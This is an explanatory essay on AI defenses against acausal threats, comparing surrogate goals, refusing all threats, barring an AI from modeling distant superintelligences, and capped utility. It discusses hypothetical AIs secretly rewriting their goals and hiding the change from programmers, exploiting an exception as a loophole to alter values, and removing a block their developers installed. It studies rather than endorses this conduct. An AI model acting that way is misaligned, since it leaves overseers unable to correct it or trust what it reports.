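### The danger of committing to the wrong goal

An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before it reflects must also choose that goal before it reflects. Even the best surrogate saved Bob much less when Alice's costs were very uncertain, and an AI that hasn't yet thought about its threateners is likely to be very uncertain about their costs.

The AI could also end up worse off with a surrogate goal than without one. The cheap sphere, which deflected 80% of threats, would save Bob 6.8 per original threat if it doubled the number of threats against him, but he would lose 5.2 per original threat if it quadrupled the number. If he thinks one of the two will happen, a permanent goal is a good bet only if he puts the chance of quadrupling below about 57%. If he could drop the goal after discovering that it attracts too many threats, adopting it would be a good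 bet at any odds.

But a goal that Bob can drop is less credible. Alice has to predict that he will still mind the sphere when she threatens it, but he would then have a strong motive to decide that the goal had been a mistake. Baumann proposed locking in the new values, but that could also block wise changes. A rule might allow Bob to revise the goal only for reasons that don't depend on who is threatening him, but nobody has worked out how to write such a rule or how a distant threatener would check it.

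Baumann hopes that the idea will tolerate small errors, or that future AIs will reason well enough to fill in the details. Because threateners also gain from the switch, he suggests that they might explain surrogate goals to their future targets in return for slightly better terms. But a lone AI can't get that advice from agents it never hears from. An indirect surrogate goal would let the AI commit early and work out the details later, but coarse threateners would still have nothing definite to threaten.

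Other kinds of hasty commitment may be worse. Kokotajlo describes the possibility that people build an AI with good values, it gets into fights with other value systems across the multiverse, and we wish we had built a paperclip maximizer instead. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on soon after first hearing of the idea, and is now glad that people can't really bind themselves like that.

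### How an AI could lose the option

Since nobody knows which surrogate goal is right, the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preserving the option to use an SPI. It calls the loss of that option SPI lock-out and distinguishes two kinds. In implementation lock-out, an earlier choice leaves an AI unable to use an SPI. In incentive lock-out, every agent could still use one, but some no longer have a reason to.

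DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of implementation lock-out. Developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals want to keep their AI from drifting away from what they intended, so they forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by allowing the AI to adopt a surrogate goal when it can't check with humans. DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment.

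That may be optimistic, because the AI itself would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether the humans are out of reach. An AI that wanted different values for other reasons could use both judgments as a loophole. A lone AI's humans may be alive and easy to ask, but they would have to hear about a specific threat before they could approve a defense against it. If the approval has to come before the AI discovers any threats, the developers need to have considered the question before the AI raises it.

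The rule also forbids less than it seems to, because an AI can be concession-equivalent without adopting new values. Whether an AI that doesn't care about the spheres would keep to such a policy depends on the same beliefs that an updateless Bob needs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect scenarios like this and, if possible, turn them into a short checklist that AIs and the people overseeing them could consult before making a commitment. It also suggests that AI companies include good explanations of SPIs in their training data. It is writing a case for preserving the option, aimed at technical staff in those companies, in which it asks for low-effort precautions rather than resource-intensive changes to training.

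The Center recognizes that such measures could backfire. For example, teaching AIs to be careful about commitments might make them delay the commitments that an SPI needs. It also acknowledges that most of the risk might come from commitment races in general, which a checklist would do little to prevent.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk considers unsettled

The Center says that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if the agent adopts them before its other bargaining commitments. It considers this more likely if foreknowledge independence is necessary.

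It also hasn't settled how much the timing of other SPIs matters, since it is still checking whether the results of DiGiovanni and colleagues hold when agents don't commit independently. More speculatively, an advanced AI might respond both to another AI's commitment and to the beliefs and decision theory that led to it. If SPIs are harder to agree on when one side moves first, an AI that waits could end up moving second and lose its chance to agree on one.

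Bob and Alice may not commit independently, even though neither can announce anything without contact. An agent that predicts the other before binding itself has moved second, just as if it had heard an announcement. Alice's threats are credible only if she has predicted Bob fairly well, so she is very unlikely to have chosen her plan independently of his. The results about independent commitments therefore apply least well to the threateners a lone AI has most reason to worry about.

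The Center says that getting the timing of surrogate goals right would become a priority if the assumptions about beliefs and verification behind the same results prove doubtful and surrogate goals turn out not to need those assumptions.

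## Refusing all threats, or not modeling distant agents, as alternatives

Bob's timing problem starts when he thinks about Alice. Yudkowsky has proposed that an early AI shouldn't think about agents like her at all. In *Modeling distant superintelligences*, on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, he applies this to any AI short of a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own judgment on a large scale. He would make an exception only if the AI's makers were extremely confident that it was robust and shared their values.

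He gives four reasons. To model a hostile superintelligence, the AI may have to run something like one inside itself, and that copy could break out. The AI could come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose owner decides what is real. It could conclude that a distant paperclip maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favor paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. And if it models an alien civilization in enough detail, the modeled aliens might be conscious, so the AI could wrong them by modeling them.

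The third reason is an acausal threat, but the second needs no threat because the attacker only has to change what the AI believes. In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to do what its programmers mean and takes its programmers to be whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs a huge number of copies of this AI. If the AI can't tell itself apart from the copies, it should conclude that it is probably one of them and that the superintelligence is causing its keystrokes.

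By default, he expects the attack to work if three things hold:

- the AI reasons about what causes its experiences;
- it expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to follow a decision theory like UDT;
- its goals depend on what it believes about its surroundings.

The attacker uses some computing power to run simulations and may gain everything the AI would ever have controlled. But the AI's own model of the attacker causes the immediate harm, so an AI without such a model is safe.

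Yudkowsky knows of no task that requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. He admits that the AI would have to avoid the subject even where it would naturally come up, for example in explaining why we see no aliens.

### The objections printed beside the proposal

One commenter on Arbital, evidently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, called it "pretty futile" to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine. He preferred to treat an AI's false belief that it is in a simulation as an ordinary failure of learning. The belief will lead the AI to make mistakes, and after the hundredth one it should learn the general lesson. But he saw a danger that, before then, the same error could occur in every part of the system at once and persist until a human stepped in.

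The reply on Arbital was that the belief might be true. If the attack works only on AIs that correctly forecast millions of simulations, the attacker will run them, since simulating an early AI takes very little compute. A remedy that only removes false beliefs would then not stop the attack.

Another objection, from a commenter, was that the hostile mind inside the AI would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens was a better way to get a powerful AI. The reply was that some designs deliberately hold an AI back, and a very capable AI that uses only a fraction of its abilities could contain a smaller, unrestrained mind. Both sides agreed that the hostile mind was not a good example for persuading people who already found AI safety hard to take seriously.

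### Whether a limited AI would keep the rule

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI would itself remove a block on modeling distant agents. Its example is an AI with reasonably benevolent goals, built for one narrow task, such as placing two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cells. The AI becomes slightly smarter than its creators and reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story in which hackers hunt a mysterious bandit whose delayed messages suggest that he isn't on Earth. It realizes that it can't be sure who its creators are either.

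While checking, the AI notices that its mind resists relating distant superintelligences to its values. Most likely, well-meaning humans installed this block. But aliens who had corrupted the AI and were posing as its creators would have wanted the same block. So the AI feels obliged to remove it, and must then defend itself with whatever goals it has. The contributor would rather make the AI's "logical immune system" sound in the first place, but has "no idea how to do this".

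A reader replied that the danger made little sense. The AI on Earth can't receive messages from a distant superintelligence, and neither can a faithful copy, which must have the same experiences, so neither can learn what the superintelligence wants. The contributor suggested that the AI would pick up on hints, as people do with someone who isn't being direct. The reader answered that an AI that received hints would know it was in a simulation, which is an ordinary kind of captivity. He conceded that if copies did outnumber the original, the AI would be right to act on that, and humans could only offer evidence that they had made it.

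The story supports a narrower conclusion than its title. The AI must already be thinking about aliens to suspect them of placing the block, so its creators' rule had partly failed before the AI removed it. A stricter rule might work, but it would have to cover the simulation hypothesis and a good deal of science fiction. The creators could also tell the AI about the rule and explain their reasons. That might make the block less suspicious, although an impostor would offer the same explanation. Nobody can tell which approach is harder, because the rule may fail and nobody knows how to design the immune system.

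### Why threateners might leave a refuser alone

An AI that never considers Alice's threat never gives in to it, so to her it looks much like an AI that considers the threat and always refuses. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reprints Yudkowsky's angry 2010 comment on the post that introduced the basilisk, in which he recommended both courses. He told readers not to think about blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He also thought it obvious that agents should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought a friendly superintelligence would probably also cancel out whatever blackmailers gained from their victims. If frightened people had made paperclips, for example, it might destroy the same number.

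*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question posted on LessWrong, quotes a later version of his argument, which holds that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock because it can always behave like one. In a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which lowers both players' payoffs by 100, a player facing a naive opponent can threaten to press Nuke unless the opponent cooperates, and then defect. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock this way. So an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

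*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* has a notation that makes the argument more exact. Let a₁ be the threatener's payoff if the target gives in, b₁ its payoff if nothing happens, and c₁ its payoff if it carries out the threat. If the threatener always follows through, it profits when the target gives in with a probability above

(b₁ − c₁) / (a₁ − c₁).

For the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players get 1 if they both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 15.

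| Threat | Threatener's gain if the target gives in | Threatener's loss if it follows through | How often the target must give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying Bob's $10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Killing Bob | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Pressing Nuke | 14 | 101 | 88% |

Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. If he gives in 28% of the time, threatening to kill him is already a bad plan, and he loses 31.6 on average instead of 40 to someone who threatens him anyway. But the less Alice loses by killing him, the less often he can give in. If she lost only 0.1, he would have to refuse about 99% of the time. A distant superintelligence might lose very little by causing suffering, so only near-total refusal would deter it.

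The policy also requires Bob to tell a threat from a trade. Suppose a distant civilization raises happy animals and will continue only if he makes paperclips. This is a trade if the civilization raises the animals for his sake and a threat if it would have raised them anyway, but he can't observe which is true.

### Threateners that refusal doesn't stop

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the threatener's plan depends on what the target will do. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* challenges a similar assumption about bargaining, the common view that if an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones, its counterpart will adapt. DiGiovanni argues that if the agent refuses to let its policy depend on the counterpart's for fear of exploitation, the counterpart can refuse for the same reason. A threatener may expect many targets to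 give in as long as its threats are unconditional. If both sides are updateless and ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken, and each will dare if it initially believes that the other will probably swerve.

In the same post, DiGiovanni doubts the reply that capable agents will all converge on one way of bargaining. How well a bargaining method works depends on whom the agent meets, and different AIs may have different histories or expectations. Even two agents that follow the same decision theory might model the situation differently. So Bob's decision to refuse is only weak evidence that Alice won't threaten him.

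Refusing all threats can still be a good choice. Suppose a share s of Alice-like agents threaten Bob's life whatever he does. If he refuses every threat, he loses 40s on average. If he has no defense and gives in 60% of the time, he loses 22, so refusing is better when s is below 55%. With a surrogate goal, he loses an average of 6 to agents that respond to his policy and 22 to the others, or 6 + 16s overall. Refusing is better than that only when s is below 25%.

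Some threateners persist because they misjudge the target. An Alice with a coarse model of Bob may know only that AIs of his kind give in 60% of the time, apart from a few that always refuse. She keeps threatening the whole group until about 52% of its members are refusers, which brings the average rate of giving in below her threshold of 29%. That is easier than getting 82% of the group to adopt the cheap platinum sphere. However, while Alice is still threatening everybody, a lone refuser loses 40, whereas a lone adopter of the sphere loses 22, the same as before adopting it.

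Others persist on purpose, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents that will accept losses to punish particular ways of making decisions. The person who posted the question claims to be such an agent, one who would occasionally nuke a rock to convince other victims that turning into a rock doesn't help. By doing so, they become a rock too, and the target has to choose between surrender and being nuked.

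With nuclear payoffs, someone who threatens everybody and always follows through comes out ahead only if at least 88% of the targets surrender. With Alice's payoffs, 29% is enough. Distance removes part of her motive to follow through, because her other victims can't see what she does to Bob and can only predict it. A punisher therefore has to be an agent whose policy others can work out, and must actually accept the losses from carrying out threats against those who refuse. Such agents may be rare, but nobody knows how rare.

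### Why Baumann would adopt the surrogate goal first

Baumann calls policies of this kind threatener-hostile because they make threats less rewarding. He includes the policy of an agent that intrinsically values punishing extortionists. He advises adopting the surrogate goal first because threateners may punish an agent for adopting such a policy by attacking whatever it values at the time (the "nuking rocks" worry).

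Oesterheld and colleagues consider it a strength of surrogate goals that they don't harm the threatener. If Bob already has the surrogate goal of preventing spheres from being made, a punisher can respond to his refusal by making one instead of killing him.

A rule against modeling distant agents makes punishment harder to use as a deterrent, because an AI that has never thought about Alice can't be deterred by the prospect of it. Its developers still can be, if they chose the rule partly so that their AI would never give in to threats.

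### Capping how bad an outcome can count

Baumann also mentions a different change to an agent's values, which Stuart Armstrong proposed. Armstrong starts with an AI whose utility U has no lower limit, so an extortionist can always threaten something worse. He looks for a level l so low that the world would realistically never fall below it unless an AI deliberately caused this. He then replaces U with the larger of U and l. The AI now treats every outcome below l as equal to l, so a threat to go further puts no extra pressure on it.

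*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three conditions for extortion to work well, one of which is that the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. A cap limits how far that condition can hold. Suppose Alice demands 10 units from Bob and threatens him with 4,000 units of harm. If he gives in 90% of the time, he expects to lose 9 in payments and 400 in executed threats. If he caps harm at 40 and treats the threat accordingly, he gives in 60% of the time. If Alice knows about the cap, she has no reason to prepare more than 40 units of harm, so his expected loss falls from 409 to 22.

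But if Alice hasn't noticed the cap, she still prepares the larger harm. Bob now refuses her 40% of the time instead of 10%, and his expected loss is about 1,606. The cap is worth having only if fewer than about a quarter of his threateners fail to notice it. Bob no longer counts the extra damage after the change, so his designers have good reason to calculate it before making the change.

A flat cap also makes the AI indifferent among terrible outcomes. Armstrong's variant keeps outcomes below l in the right order but scores them all slightly better than l itself, so extortionists would aim for exactly l. Oddly, an AI stuck at l would then prefer to make things a little worse.

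The floor is hard to set for an AI that cares about the whole universe. Armstrong needs a floor low enough that natural events alone wouldn't reach it. If the AI adds up suffering everywhere, ordinary suffering in a large enough universe could pass any floor, and the AI would stop caring about suffering at all. The AI could instead cap how much harm it counts from each threatener, but it would then have to recognize which harms come from threats.

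### The four defenses compared

| Defense | Does the AI still concede? | What happens when a threatener follows through | What the threatener must know | What can go wrong if the AI reflects later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | As often as before | Something harmless, if the threatener aimed at the surrogate | That the AI minds the surrogate as much as the original goal | It deletes or replaces the surrogate |
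| Refusing all threats | Never | The full harm | That the AI will refuse | It finds a threat that seems worth paying to avoid |
| Not modeling distant agents | Never, while the rule holds | The full harm | That its threat will never enter the AI's calculations | It removes the rule and has no other defense |
| Capped utility | Yes, but less to extreme threats | The harm prepared, which need not exceed the cap | Where the cap is | It decides that the cap misstates what its makers care about |

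Refusal depends most on the AI's decision theory, because an AI that isn't updateless may give in once it is convinced of a specific threat. An AI with capped values has less reason to change its mind, because by those values, restoring the old ones would only make it easier to extort. It is least likely to reconsider if its values don't refer to what its makers want. Otherwise, it may notice that its makers still care about outcomes below the cap.

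An AI that doesn't model distant agents also gives up any trade with them. Yudkowsky would leave such trades to a later, friendly AI.

### Which defenses work together

Developers could combine an exclusion rule with a surrogate goal so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. They would install the goal and then keep the AI from thinking about distant agents. While the rule holds, the AI has no reason to revise the goal and doesn't come across a particular threat. If the rule fails, the goal still gives the AI some protection. The developers would have to choose the surrogate themselves, and they would need to know something about distant threateners to choose well. They would also have to decide how much to teach the AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk would like training data to contain good explanations of SPIs, but an AI under this rule could study them only as they apply to nearby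 agents.

Refusing by default would also be a sensible backup for the rule. An AI that finds itself thinking about Alice could refuse her until it has consulted its makers.

Capping the original goal would help with one problem Baumann raised for surrogate goals, which is that a threatener who wants higher stakes may threaten the original goal as well. If Bob's fear for his life is capped at 40 while his dislike of spheres keeps growing with their size, Alice can raise the stakes beyond 40 only with bigger spheres. Bob would also be no harder to extort than before, so Alice would have less reason to punish him for the cap. The cap doesn't help if Alice never learns about the spheres.

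### What a surrogate goal adds for an AI that always refuses

If refusal deterred every threatener, an AI that reliably refuses would gain nothing from a surrogate goal, because nobody would threaten it. The goal helps only against threateners that go ahead anyway and are willing to target the surrogate. Suppose that of every ten threateners, Bob's policy of refusing deters eight, one threatens him regardless but would target the sphere instead of his life, and one threatens his life regardless. The surrogate goal then helps Bob only against the one willing to target the sphere.

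| Bob's defense | Average loss per threatener, by U |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Surrogate goal, giving in 60% of the time | 7.6 |
| Refusing all threats | 8 |
| Both | 4 |

The combination saves Bob 4 compared with refusal alone, entirely because of the one threatener in ten that ignores his firmness but notices his sphere. Such a threatener might have committed to threatening everybody but made an exception for surrogate goals, or it might punish refusers using as few resources as it can. A threatener that misjudges Bob's firmness because it models him coarsely probably misses the sphere too.

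Refusing all threats also makes the surrogate goal less credible. An agent that never gives in to threats satisfies concession equivalence trivially, so its responses give Alice no evidence that it minds spheres. She would have to examine its values directly. A punisher that couldn't do this would target Bob's life instead, because it would be sure that target mattered.

The benefit grows with the harm at stake. If Bob always refuses, and an executed threat harmed him by 4,000 instead of 40 while the shares stayed the same, the surrogate goal would spare him 400 per threatener. An AI that expects to refuse every threat can therefore still have reason to adopt a surrogate goal, mainly to protect itself against the rare threateners that neither back down nor leave it alone.
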